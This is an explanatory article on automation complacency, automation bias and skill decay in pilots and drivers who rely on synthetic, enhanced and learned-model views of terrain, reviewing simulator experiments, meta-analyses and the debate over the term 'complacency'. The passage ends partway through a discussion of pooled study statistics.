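# Automation complacency and skill loss in operators who use AI-generated views of terrain

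## What is an AI-generated view of terrain?

An AI-generated view of terrain is a picture of the surroundings that software composes, completes or annotates for a person who is flying or driving, using learned models for some or all of the work. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from hand-written rules. The operator may need the picture because fog, dust or darkness hides the ground, because the vehicle has no window, or because the picture adds marks that the real scene lacks. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked for decades whether operators who get this kind of help check less, doubt their own judgement, and lose skills that they need when the help stops. Most of their evidence comes from older kinds of display, such as symbols on transparent screens and terrain drawn from databases,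 so it matters which kind of picture a result comes from and how the machine makes it.

### A landing in dust

When a helicopter lands on dry sand, its rotor blows up a cloud of dust that can hide everything outside the windows in the last moments before touchdown. Pilots call this brownout, or whiteout over snow. Major John Peters, lead test pilot of a British landing-aid programme during the war in Afghanistan, said in Shephard Media's *MOD scientists display technology to manage ‘helicopter brownout’* that the dust can "completely obscure all visual references". Brownout is one example of a degraded visual environment, in which a pilot or driver can't see enough of the outside scene to steer by.

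Losing sight of the ground is a bigger problem in helicopters than in most aeroplanes. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Airworthiness Approval of Synthetic Vision Systems, Synthetic Vision Guidance Systems* (2021), helicopters are inherently unstable, and without a stabilisation system the pilot must keep their hands on the controls at all times and constantly scan outside. A pilot who can't see the ground can't see sideways drift, and a helicopter that touches down while drifting can roll over. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's article *Helicopter vision dialed up* reports that flight testing found no single solution that gives a clear view through snow, sand and smoke. In the U.S. Army's *Owning the environment*, an experimental test pilot says it takes "varsity-level moves" to land a Black Hawk safely in a tight, dusty clearing at the Army's desert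 test site in Yuma.

With a display, the same pilot sees a drawn landing zone. In one set of trials, the US Army fitted a research Black Hawk with radar, ladar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and an infrared camera. A computer combined the sensor data with stored terrain data into a three-dimensional model, which the pilot saw along with landing guidance. Twelve test pilots from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom flew the helicopter and found the guidance and cueing intuitive and easy to use, though their evaluations were qualitative. Radar worked in all conditions, but rain shortened its range. Ladar could not penetrate fog or whiteout. The infrared camera had less range in fog and rain and did not work in whiteout.

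Unlike the pilot's view through the window, the display may show some ground from a measurement taken a moment ago and some from a survey done years ago. Both look the same when drawn as a smoothly shaded surface, unless the designers mark the difference.

### Synthetic vision

Synthetic vision is a computer-drawn view of terrain and obstacles made from stored databases and the vehicle's measured position, without a camera. The computer holds a grid of ground elevations, plus lists of obstacles, runways and water. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors supply the aircraft's position, altitude and attitude (which way it points and leans). The computer uses this information to draw what a person in the cockpit would see on a clear day, usually as the background to the normal flight instruments. Many systems add a flight path vector, which is a symbol showing where the aircraft is actually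 going, or a highway-in-the-sky, which is a flight path drawn in perspective as a tunnel for the pilot to follow.

The spacing of the elevation grid limits how accurately the picture can show terrain. The FAA long accepted a spacing of 30 arc-seconds, a little over 900 metres at the equator, but now asks for 15 or finer in new systems. NASA experiments had found that the coarser grid "rounds off" peaks and fills in valleys. Averaging the elevations in each cell would have this effect. If a steep hill stands 300 metres above flat ground and covers a tenth of its cell, the average rises by only 30 metres, and the picture shows the summit 270 metres too low. The FAA's remedy is to store the highest elevation in each cell, so that errors make terrain look too high rather than too low. The same NASA work found that pilots preferred finer grids, but that even the coarse one could give them more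 situational awareness than conventional instruments did.

A synthetic view can be wrong without looking wrong, so designers add cross-checks. *Augmentation of Cognition and Perception Through Advanced Synthetic Vision Technology*, by Prinzel, Kramer and colleagues, describes a NASA system from the mid-2000s that compared the drawn scene with independent sources such as a radar altimeter, weather radar and enhanced vision sensors. If they did not match, the system alerted the pilot and switched to a simpler display. For the altimeter check, the aircraft's altitude minus its radar height above the ground should equal the elevation in the database. Prinzel and colleagues wrote that the monitoring "effectively prevents" pilots from using misleading information, which seems too strong, because a radar altimeter measures height above the ground below the aircraft and will not detect a new mast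 two kilometres ahead. They also wrote that the system at that time drew only "known" hazards, meaning those in the database, those in official notices to pilots, and vehicles that broadcast their position.

### Enhanced vision, and the two combined

Enhanced vision is a live sensor image shown where the naked eye sees poorly. The sensor may be an infrared camera, a millimetre-wave radar or a low-light camera. Because the image is live, it can include a truck that is missing from the database. An infrared camera responds to heat, so its picture differs from what the eye would see in more than brightness. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Enhanced Vision System, Enhanced Flight Vision System* (2025) explains that warm objects stand out on a dark night, while two surfaces of different colour can merge into one. The image is usually monochrome and flat, and it lacks some of the depth cues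 of the natural scene.

US rules distinguish two grades of enhanced vision. The basic grade only adds to the pilot's awareness, and a pilot may not use it to descend below the height at which the runway must be in sight. The higher grade, an enhanced flight vision system, shows the sensor image on a head-up display (a transparent display in the pilot's forward line of sight), together with flight symbols aligned with the world outside. Pilots may use this image in place of natural vision for part of the approach, and with some systems all the way to touchdown. The FAA treats synthetic vision, however, as a supplement that cannot replace natural vision.

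A combined system uses both. The FAA gives the example of an arrival that begins on the synthetic picture and then "gradually and smoothly" changes over to the sensor image near the runway. The two pictures have to line up within 5 milliradians, or about 3 metres for an object 600 metres away. The FAA also asks that the system indicate the mode in use and make large discrepancies between the pictures obvious to the crew. Without these cues, a smooth blend would hide from pilots where the view changes from stored survey data to live sensor measurements.

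### Augmented reality overlays

An augmented reality overlay draws symbols or imagery over a real scene, viewed through glass or on video, and aligns them with it. *Smart Camera System for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Delgado, White and Abernathy, describes a video version that NASA flew in the early 2000s on the X-38, a prototype crew-return vehicle with no windows. Ground crews first calibrated the camera to find its exact pointing angles and field of view. In flight, the computer received the latitude, longitude, altitude, pitch, heading and roll more than five times a second. It then built a synthetic scene from the camera's viewpoint and laid runways, buildings and no-fly zones over the live video. Laptops of the time displayed 5 to 15 frames a second.

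Small errors in those numbers move the markers a long way. If the heading is wrong by one degree, the marker for an object three kilometres away appears about 50 metres to one side of it.

During one X-38 flight, ice formed on the camera window and hid part of the view. The overlays still marked the landmarks and the landing zone correctly, and the astronauts in the remote cockpit kept relying on the display. Delgado and colleagues count this as a safety benefit, and on that flight it was. But the display remained usable for navigation even though part of it no longer showed current conditions, so a vehicle parked on the landing zone behind the ice would not have appeared.

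### What learned models add

None of this requires machine learning, because software can render a terrain database using geometry, and infrared images come from a camera. Learned models can be used at four points, which differ in how much they change the picture.

*Detection* adds a cue, a mark on or near an object that draws attention to it. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), Chigot, Wilson and colleagues at Airbus and the University of Toulouse trained standard detection models to find runways, using a mix of real and computer-made images. The models were accurate when the researchers controlled how the images were generated and mixed. The researchers also tested the models at night, a condition missing from the real training photographs, and found that a special method for adapting the models to it helped. A detector is least dependable in conditions absent from its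 training images, and those are often the rare conditions in which the pilot most wants help.

Generative models, which produce new pictures, have entered the field partly because such images are scarce. *Bootstrapping Corner Cases* (2025) uses two of these models, Pix2Pix and Stable Diffusion, to add objects to images. The resulting images are training data for detectors of other aircraft, and pilots do not use them to fly.

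*Fusion* combines data from several sensors into one image. A simple program averages the data by a fixed rule, while a learned one can favour radar in one part of the scene and infrared in another. *Sharpening* uses a network trained on pairs of poor and clear images to turn a hazy input into a plausible clean output. The network adds detail that the sensor did not record, based on what similar scenes usually look like. In *terrain building*, a model similarly estimates ground heights from satellite images or radar returns and fills the gaps between measurements.

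A detection error adds a false mark to an accurate image or leaves out a mark that should be there, and the operator can check the marks against the image. Sharpening and terrain building can make the image itself wrong, and the operator then has no underlying image to compare it with.

Prinzel and colleagues expected software to find hazards in infrared and radar data and draw them for the pilot. They counted it as an advantage that pilots would no longer need long and costly training in how to read such images. Skipping that training does save time and money, but it also leaves pilots without the skill to look at the raw image and disagree with the software.

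### Systems in use and on trial

Most certified aircraft views still use databases, sensors or both, and none of the systems described here needs a learned model to draw the ground. Gulfstream won US approval for a synthetic-vision flight display around the start of 2008. Garmin's G1000 cockpit draws synthetic terrain, and tablet apps such as ForeFlight and Garmin Pilot bring the same kind of picture to very small aircraft without certified equipment. Dassault's FalconEye, on its Falcon business jets, combines database terrain with camera images on a head-up display. Gulfstream's G500 has had US approval since 2018 to land with the sensor image as the only visual reference, within visibility limits.

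A cockpit announced as using AI may not have an AI-generated view of terrain. *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System* (Ryan, 2026), published in October 2026, describes a planned light-jet cockpit with six touchscreens, where the AI is in a pilot assistant called SyberPilot, not in a view of the ground. Flight tests should begin in 2027 and deliveries in 2032. *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (AirPro News, 2026) reports flight tests of two AI cockpit algorithms meant for a version of the fighter due in the 2030s. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen, BAE bets* (Sampson, 2026) describes a new BAE Systems helmet display that is supposed to turn a fighter pilot into a one-person command centre. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects more AI in cockpits and is working towards AI requirements for specific domains, according to *EASA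 Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a report from demonstrations in Cologne.

Learned views are already common in ground vehicles. Tesla's cars show the driver a drawn street scene in which neural networks use camera images to place the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. Some of the cars also build a three-dimensional picture of nearby obstacles for parking. This is fully an AI-generated view, although the driver can still see the road through the windscreen. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz sell head-up displays that lay navigation arrows over the road, a form of augmented reality that needs much less machine learning. Tank crews need such displays more than car drivers do, because they see very little with the hatches closed. Israel's Merkava Barak tank gives its commander a helmet display fed by cameras around the hull.

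### How the picture can be wrong

| Error | Example | Noticeable from the picture alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated database | A crane went up last month, and the picture shows empty air | No |
| Position error | Interference with satellite navigation shifts the whole scene sideways | Rarely, because the shifted scene still looks coherent |
| Misalignment | A drawn runway outline sits beside the runway in the video | Yes, while the live image is clear |
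| Delay | The overlay trails behind the scene when a helicopter turns | Yes, during manoeuvres |
| Missing object | LED approach lights give off too little heat for an older infrared camera | No |
| Smoothed detail | A coarse elevation grid lowers a sharp peak | No |
| Invented detail | A sharpening model paints unbroken ground across a ditch | No |

Operators can catch an error only when two things on the screen disagree, or when the picture disagrees with the feel of the controls. Delay is the clearest example. Delgado and colleagues saw it with data from an Army UH-1 helicopter, where an old mechanical gyro unit made parts of the overlay lag. They judged the problem mostly aesthetic, but it would matter more in a precise hover. At a turn rate of 20 degrees a second, a lag of 100 milliseconds puts a mark two degrees off, or about 17 metres at a distance of 500 metres. The FAA sets 100 milliseconds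 as its normal limit for enhanced flight vision, and warns that delay can lead pilots into oscillations as they chase an image that trails their inputs.

Operators can see misalignment only when they have a live image to compare with the generated view, and in thick fog they may not have one. To catch the remaining errors, they need something outside the picture to check it against, such as another instrument, a chart, a second crew member, or a look through the window.

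Learned sharpening may make this worse in one particular way. A raw infrared image gives its weakness away through noise and low contrast, and a pilot who sees a grainy picture has a reason to doubt it. A model that cleans up the grain takes away that warning, whether or not it has recovered what was really there. (Whether realistic pictures do in fact win more trust is a question for experiments.)

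How operators handle errors they cannot see depends partly on their attitude to the system. Trust is the operator's belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is using the system's output without checking it independently. A pilot in a dust cloud may distrust the display but still rely on it because there is nothing else to follow. Self-confidence is the operator's belief that they can do the task unaided, and it affects how readily they override a picture that seems wrong. Automation complacency is checking the system less often than its failures warrant.

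Skill decay is the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice. Approval of these systems already depends on pilots being able to land without the image. In its guidance on enhanced flight vision, the FAA assumes that if the image fails late in the approach, enough natural visibility will remain for the pilot to flare (raise the nose just before touchdown) and roll out by eye.

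## What is automation complacency?

Checking a generated view against something outside it takes attention away from flying or driving. An operator who checks too rarely is complacent, and may miss failures or notice them late. Older definitions of complacency were vaguer. In 1976 NASA's aviation incident-reporting scheme defined it as a kind of self-satisfaction, and in 1981 the researcher Earl Wiener called it a state with "a low index of suspicion". Prinzel (2002) quotes both definitions in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, and adds that researchers agreed that complacency was a serious problem but did not agree on what it was or how to measure it.

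Later definitions describe behaviour, which an observer can at least try to record. These definitions generally require that a person is monitoring an automated system, that they monitor it less than some standard calls for, and that performance suffers as a result (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*).

Automation bias, a related idea from research on decision aids, covers two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, as when interference with satellite navigation shifts the drawn runway 40 metres to the left and the pilot lines up on the drawing. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a parked truck is missing from the picture and the pilot descends towards it. Prinzel describes a real error of omission, the crash of a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 at Detroit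 in August 1987, in which 154 people died. The take-off warning did not sound, and the crew did not use the taxi checklist, which would have shown them that the flaps and slats were still retracted.

Complacency and automation bias overlap but are not the same. A pilot who never looks out of the window is complacent and may make either kind of error. But a pilot can also look out, see that the runway is in the wrong place, and follow the display anyway, which is bias without complacency. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley classed both as "misuse", meaning overreliance that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions.

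### The 1993 experiment

An early attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory did not work. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an automated adviser that failed twice in two hours. According to Prinzel, participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) thought the session had been too short and had given participants too little to do. Pilots who reported complacency had usually been doing several tasks at once.

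In two experiments, forty participants, none of them pilots, had several jobs to do in a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults. Each participant used a joystick to hold a drifting target in the middle of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. Software monitored four gauges with moving pointers. When it detected that a pointer had drifted off centre, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press the right key.

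Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants the software always caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%), and for others it always caught 9 (56.25%). For the rest it alternated between these two rates from block to block. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it.

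The difference between constant and varying software was not significant in the first block, but it was in every later block. After the fourth block, people with the varying software caught more than 80% of the faults that it missed, while detection in the constant groups stayed low. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that people who watched the gauges without any software detected over 70% of faults, so constant automation made people worse at noticing faults than no automation. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant groups improved but still did not catch up.

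Joystick and fuel scores were about the same in all groups, so the people who caught more faults did not do worse on the other tasks. More surprisingly, people monitored software that missed seven faults in ten minutes about as poorly as software that missed two. If complacency came simply from trusting a reliable machine, the less reliable one should have kept people alert. The researchers attributed the result to "premature cognitive commitment", the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for a first impression that sticks because nothing prompts the person to think again. On this account, software whose performance varies keeps prompting people to reconsider. But with only 24 people spread over four conditions, the experiment could also easily have missed a real difference between the two constant rates. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people did catch more failures when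 the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people working by hand.

In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the experiment with the gauges in the centre of the screen, and constant automation still led to poor monitoring. This matters for head-up displays, because designers put information in the pilot's line of sight partly so the pilot will notice it.

A terrain database is much like the constant condition because it is right on almost every flight. The reliability of a learned model's view might vary more, for example by being good in clear air and poor in fog, but this variation can keep operators alert only if they can see it. Tan and colleagues study "silent reliability degradation", in which the system gives no sign that it has become worse and operators have to infer this from scattered errors. In the 1993 experiment, anyone could check the gauges to see what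 the software had missed, but a pilot in a dust cloud has no similar way to check a view of the ground.

### Where the attention goes

In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency by how people divide their attention. Manual tasks need a response every few seconds and neglecting them has immediately visible effects, while an automated task usually runs without intervention. An operator with too much to do therefore shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to much the same process, since an operator who has not attended to the contradicting evidence tends to follow the system.

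If they are right, complacency should disappear when the operator has nothing else to do. It did in the 1993 study, where participants who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. But failures in that study occurred every few minutes. A pilot may go years without one, and attention can drift even when there is no other task to do. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. Giving a pilot less to do may therefore not improve monitoring for long.

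The account also predicts that experts will be complacent too, because experience does not remove the competition between tasks and may add a long record of the system being right. Merritt and colleagues report that studies have found complacency in experts and novices alike. Training is a harder case. Practice at the manual tasks may free some attention, but nothing ensures that the operator spends it on checking, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. (Training in which operators meet actual failures is a different kind of practice.)

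How much attention automation frees is less certain than the theory suggests. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings on cars that steer and keep their distance while the driver supervises. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with a less suitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

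### How researchers measure it

The simplest measure of complacency is the miss rate, the share of failures that operators do not notice. It works well in experiments with many failures but badly when failures are very rare.

Suppose that a new mast is missing from a synthetic view, and that a pilot can see it through the window for ten seconds before it is too late to turn. A careful pilot looks out every 12 seconds, which we assume is the right rate given the pilot's other tasks. Because the timing of the looks is unrelated to the position of the mast, the careful pilot misses it one time in six. A complacent pilot, who looks out every 40 seconds, misses it three times in four. If 240 pilots each meet one such mast and 24 of them are complacent, the complacent pilots miss 18 masts and the 216 careful pilots miss 36. Two thirds of the misses therefore come from pilots who checked as often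 as they should have. The other six complacent pilots see the mast, so they appear to be careful.

With a dozen masts per pilot, careful pilots would miss about two each and complacent pilots about nine, so the two groups would be easy to tell apart. Laboratory tasks can include a dozen failures, but realistic simulator trials often can't, because pilots start looking for more surprises after the first one.

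Response time gives more information than a hit or miss, and researchers often count a very slow response as a sign of complacency. But an operator who responds slowly may have seen the problem at once and then taken a long time to decide what to do.

A more direct method is to record where operators look and compare that with an ideal checking rate. Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Gouraud and colleagues cite others in which people looked less at the raw information when they had automation than when they worked by hand. The ideal rate is hard to set. In the example, each look covers ten seconds, or one 360th of an hour. If an undrawn mast turns up once in 1,000 flying hours, only one look in 360,000 will find one. Whether the other looks are worthwhile depends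 on what else the pilot could have done with the time and how bad a collision would be, so sensible analysts could set very different rates.

Eye tracking has an extra problem with head-up displays because the symbols and the ground behind them lie in the same direction. A record of gaze may show that the pilot looked towards the runway, but not whether the pilot was attending to the drawn outline or to the vehicle inside it.

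Researchers use questionnaires to try to identify people who are likely to become complacent. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the complacency-potential rating scale in 1993, choosing 16 statements from a pool of 100. For one statement, respondents rate how far they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021), a review from the US research organisation MITRE, reports that the scale has a correlation of 0.71 with a questionnaire on everyday mental lapses and 0.60 with one on proneness to boredom. The first correlation means that the two measures share about half their variance, so the scale may measure general absent-mindedness as well as attitudes to automation.

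Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation under heavy workload, and tested them on 475 people online. Answers to the statements about monitoring correlated at 0.42, ignoring the sign, with how complacent people were in imagined situations. The older scale mostly measured trust in particular machines. But people only reported how often they would check in the imagined situations, so the result links one set of self-reports to another. Merritt and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a stronger test.

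### The dispute over the word

Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor machines, objected that even an operator who checks a system at the best possible rate will miss some failures. Calling that operator complacent blames them for chance. The 1993 task shows how neglect can be reasonable. If a participant using the software that handled 87.5% of faults had ignored the gauges, the software would still have dealt with 14 of the 16 faults, which may well be more than people managed by hand.

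In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called complacency a folk model, a familiar word that takes the place of an explanation. An investigator finds that a crew missed something, calls the crew complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason they missed it. Accounts of the Detroit crash come close to this. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to the crew's complacent reliance on automation, but the main evidence for complacency is that they did not use the checklist, which is what complacency is supposed to explain. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study of NASA's incident reports in which 77% of cases of suspected over-reliance involved a probable failure of vigilance. Both judgements rest on reports written after the event, so the figure does little to show whether over-reliance caused the failures of vigilance or the reverse.

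Other explanations often fit just as well. An Eastern Air Lines L-1011 slowly descended and crashed in clear weather while its crew, busy with a warning light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. Complacency about the autopilot could explain this, but so could attentional tunnelling, in which people focus on one thing for so long that they miss important events.

Defenders of the concept reply that it is no longer circular once researchers measure checking separately from its outcome. An operator can then be complacent on a flight where nothing fails, and a theory of complacency can be proved wrong. The 1993 results are also a partial answer to Moray's objection. Participants with the 56.25% software had seven faults to find in each block, compared with an average of four and a half for people with the varying software, but they found a smaller share. If they had ignored the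 gauges, the software would have dealt with only 9 faults in 16, well below what people achieved by hand. A sensible division of attention does not explain that behaviour, though the instruction to focus on the other tasks may have encouraged it.

The complaint that the term "complacency" blames operators is partly fair. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency mostly to workload and to how the automation behaves, both of which designers choose. But a questionnaire used to identify complacency-prone people shifts attention back to the operator's character. Even for someone who accepts the concept, "complacent" is a poor description of a crew unless somebody knows how often they checked and how often they should have.

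### Whether a display counts as automation

A generated view of terrain does not steer anything, but it is still automation under the scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000. They divided automation into four stages according to the part of the human's work that the machine takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Different parts of a generated view belong to different stages.

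| Part of the system | Stage | What the pilot still does |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared image | Acquiring | Interprets the image, decides and flies |
| Terrain drawn from a database and the aircraft's position | Acquiring and analysing | Judges the danger, decides and flies |
| Cue on a detected vehicle | Acquiring and analysing | Checks the mark, looks for unmarked objects, decides and flies |
| Highway-in-the-sky | Deciding | Accepts or rejects the path and flies it |
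| Autopilot that follows that path | Acting | Monitors |

Automation can also do more or less of the work within a stage. A pilot who sees the raw image from an infrared camera has to interpret it, whereas a learned model that sharpens the image does some of the interpreting first. The degree of automation is higher when a system handles a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely people's performance followed the ranking, on a scale from -1 to 1. More automation tended to improve routine performance while it worked (an average of 0.51). It also tended to worsen performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves (-0.34),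 and to reduce situation awareness, which is knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next (-0.29). In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) compares this pattern to felling trees.

The costs were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. This is mildly reassuring for terrain views, because most of them do not choose actions, although a highway-in-the-sky does. However, the failure results came from complete breakdowns, in which people knew that they had to take over. A terrain view can also fail by showing a convincing picture of the wrong ground, which gives the pilot no reason to take over.

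Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results apply to complex workplaces, which they consider fundamentally different from simple laboratory tasks. They tested trained crews in a simulated nuclear power plant, where the crews used a computerised procedure system manually and at three degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their situation awareness on the researchers' measure. They concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

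Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result, but their main point is a good one. In the simulation, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. A working aid ought to help people handle a broken valve, and the result does not show what would happen if the aid itself were wrong. They also pointed out that eight crews in each condition may be too few to show a difference, and that the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. They accepted that the meta-analysis had little data from professionals in realistic settings, and that it is still unknown whether its result holds there.

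### Out of the loop

Complacency concerns whether the operator notices a failure. The out-of-the-loop problem also includes what happens next, when an operator who has been watching must understand the situation and take control. Gouraud and colleagues describe the problem as a loss of situation awareness that can begin with perception and then spread to understanding and anticipation. They cite experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which operators who had been removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately when something went wrong.

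Short spells of automation may do little harm of this kind. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between performing a task by hand for ten minutes and letting software do it for ten minutes. Over four such cycles, they found no significant loss when people returned to manual control. But each group had only six people, and a pilot might use a synthetic view for months rather than ten minutes.

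The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers think people do a task unreliably, so they automate what they can and leave people the rest. The operator has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly over long periods, and then take over with skills they have had little chance to practise. The takeover also tends to come in abnormal conditions, so it may need more skill than the everyday task did. For example, if a helicopter pilot is using a synthetic view to land in dust and the display fails in the last few metres, the pilot has to land by eye with almost nothing to see.

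## Do pilots miss what a synthetic view leaves out?

A synthetic view of an airport shows the runway, but not a truck that broke down on it five minutes ago. In clear air the pilot can still see the truck through the window if they look outside and pay attention. Researchers call a rare or unexpected event like this off-nominal. Since 1980 they have staged such events in flight simulators and counted how many pilots miss them. The displays in these experiments showed flight symbols, computed flight paths or terrain from databases, not pictures from learned models.

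### An obstacle on the runway

*Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980) reports the best-known early experiment, which tested a head-up display that showed the flight path in symbols. Eight airline pilots flew a Boeing 727 simulator in low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. Each flew 18 approaches with the head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. When an unexpected obstacle was on the runway, pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two pilots never saw the obstacle when they were using the display. At an approach speed of 70 metres a second, an aircraft travels nearly 170 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds.

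In all conditions, the pilots held the correct path more accurately with the same display than with conventional instruments, both vertically and sideways.

A sample of eight pilots is weak evidence by itself. If each pilot met the obstacle once with each display, and the two misses fell at random among those 16 encounters, both would occur with the head-up display nearly one time in four. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) note that the 1980 study applied no statistical test to the detections. They also cite a meta-analysis from 2000 that confirmed pilots detect very rare events less well with head-up displays, although the displays helped with most tasks.

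The pilots who missed the obstacle were probably looking ahead through the display, not down at their instruments. *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display*, which seems to describe the same flights, reports that all but one of the pilots stayed head-up and flew with the display after descending below the cloud. With symbols drawn over the runway, they could look straight at the obstacle without noticing it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means missing something plainly visible because attention is on something else. It also happens outside simulators. Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, gives the example of a pilot landing at a quiet airport who did not notice a maintenance vehicle on the runway with its beacons flashing.

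### Aircraft, towers and shifted runways

Researchers at two NASA centres and the University of Illinois later ran similar tests with synthetic vision and other new displays. They put an aircraft or a radio tower in or near the flight path, shifted the runway, or placed another aircraft on it. To surprise the pilots, they could save the event for the last landing in an otherwise normal series.

In 2004 Thomas and Wickens used eye tracking to study how pilots flying with a synthetic view differed in detecting outside events that the display did not show. Iani and Wickens, in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (2007), cite that work as giving some statistical support to the concern that pilots miss such events. Wickens and Alexander reviewed the question again in 2009. According to Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, pilots in these studies missed more events when a vivid three-dimensional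 cockpit display attracted their attention.

The usual explanation is attentional tunnelling, in which a pilot focuses on one source of information for longer than the risk of neglecting the others justifies. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, lists four conditions that produce it: a head-up display, a compelling three-dimensional display, a fault the pilot is trying to fix, and automation complacency. Because complacency is only one of these conditions, a pilot can also tunnel on a display they do not trust at all.

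If researchers call a display compelling because pilots ignore other things while using it, they can't also say that pilots ignore those things because the display is compelling. Iani and Wickens recognise this problem and address it by choosing the display features before the experiment, then testing whether pilots become harder to interrupt. The evidence for such an effect is weaker than intuition suggests. The textbook *Applied Attention Theory* notes in its chapter *Executive Control* that researchers have had difficulty capturing the effect of engagement in experiments.

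A pilot can be truly surprised only once, so an experiment can test each pilot on only one surprising event. Suppose that 55% of pilots miss the event with a certain display and 33% miss it without the display. An experiment would need about 75 pilots in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few simulator studies can recruit 150 pilots, so researchers have had to combine small studies.

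### The pooled analysis of 2009

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) collected 26 studies that reported how often pilots missed an off-nominal event. Each study had to use pilots, flying a simulator or test aircraft, who had not been trained for the event or warned about it. The event had to have a clear beginning, such as a warning light coming on, and require a response that the experimenters could measure.

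The researchers then added up the raw counts from the studies, so larger studies counted for more. For example, if pilots missed 1 of 5 events in one study and 30 of 50 in another, the combined rate would be 31 of 55, or 56%.

Across 26 studies, pilots missed 32% of the events. Every event was visible enough to detect if the pilot expected it and attended to the right place. The differences between displays were largest for events outside the window.

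| Events and display | Missed with the display | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window, highway-in-the-sky | 45% | 22% |
| Outside the window, highway-in-the-sky, first event only | 55% | 33% |
| Outside the window, head-up display | 36% | 27% |
| Inside the cockpit, head-up display | 46% | 51% (not a significant difference) |

Surprise mattered about as much as the display. Pilots missed an outside event 50% of the time when it was the first event they met in the experiment, but only 23% of the time when it came later. They missed 41% of events inside the cockpit in both cases. Hooey and colleagues suggest that a warning light is never as surprising as an aircraft on the runway, because pilots see abnormal readings more often in normal flying.

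Pilots missed 20% of events while taxiing, 39% on approach, 47% in cruise and 50% on departure. The departure figure comes from a single study of eight pilots.

Pilots can also miss errors on displays that have no picture of the ground. When air traffic control sent a faulty instruction by text alone, pilots missed the fault 69% of the time, compared with 38% when they also heard it by voice. Drawing the route on a map made no difference overall. It may have helped with instructions that were unsafe but possible to follow, such as a turn onto an occupied taxiway. Pilots missed 75% of these with the drawing and 86% without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

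### How far to trust the pooled figures

Adding raw counts across studies can create a difference that appears in none of them. Suppose one study uses a hard-to-see aircraft, which pilots miss in half of their encounters with or without a highway-in-the-sky. It records 40 encounters with the highway and 10 without. Another study uses an easy-to-see aircraft, which pilots miss in a tenth of encounters either way, and records 10 encounters with the highway and 40 without. Combined, pilots miss the aircraft in 21 of 50 encounters with the highway (42%) and 9 of 50 without it (18%), although the highway had no effect in either study.

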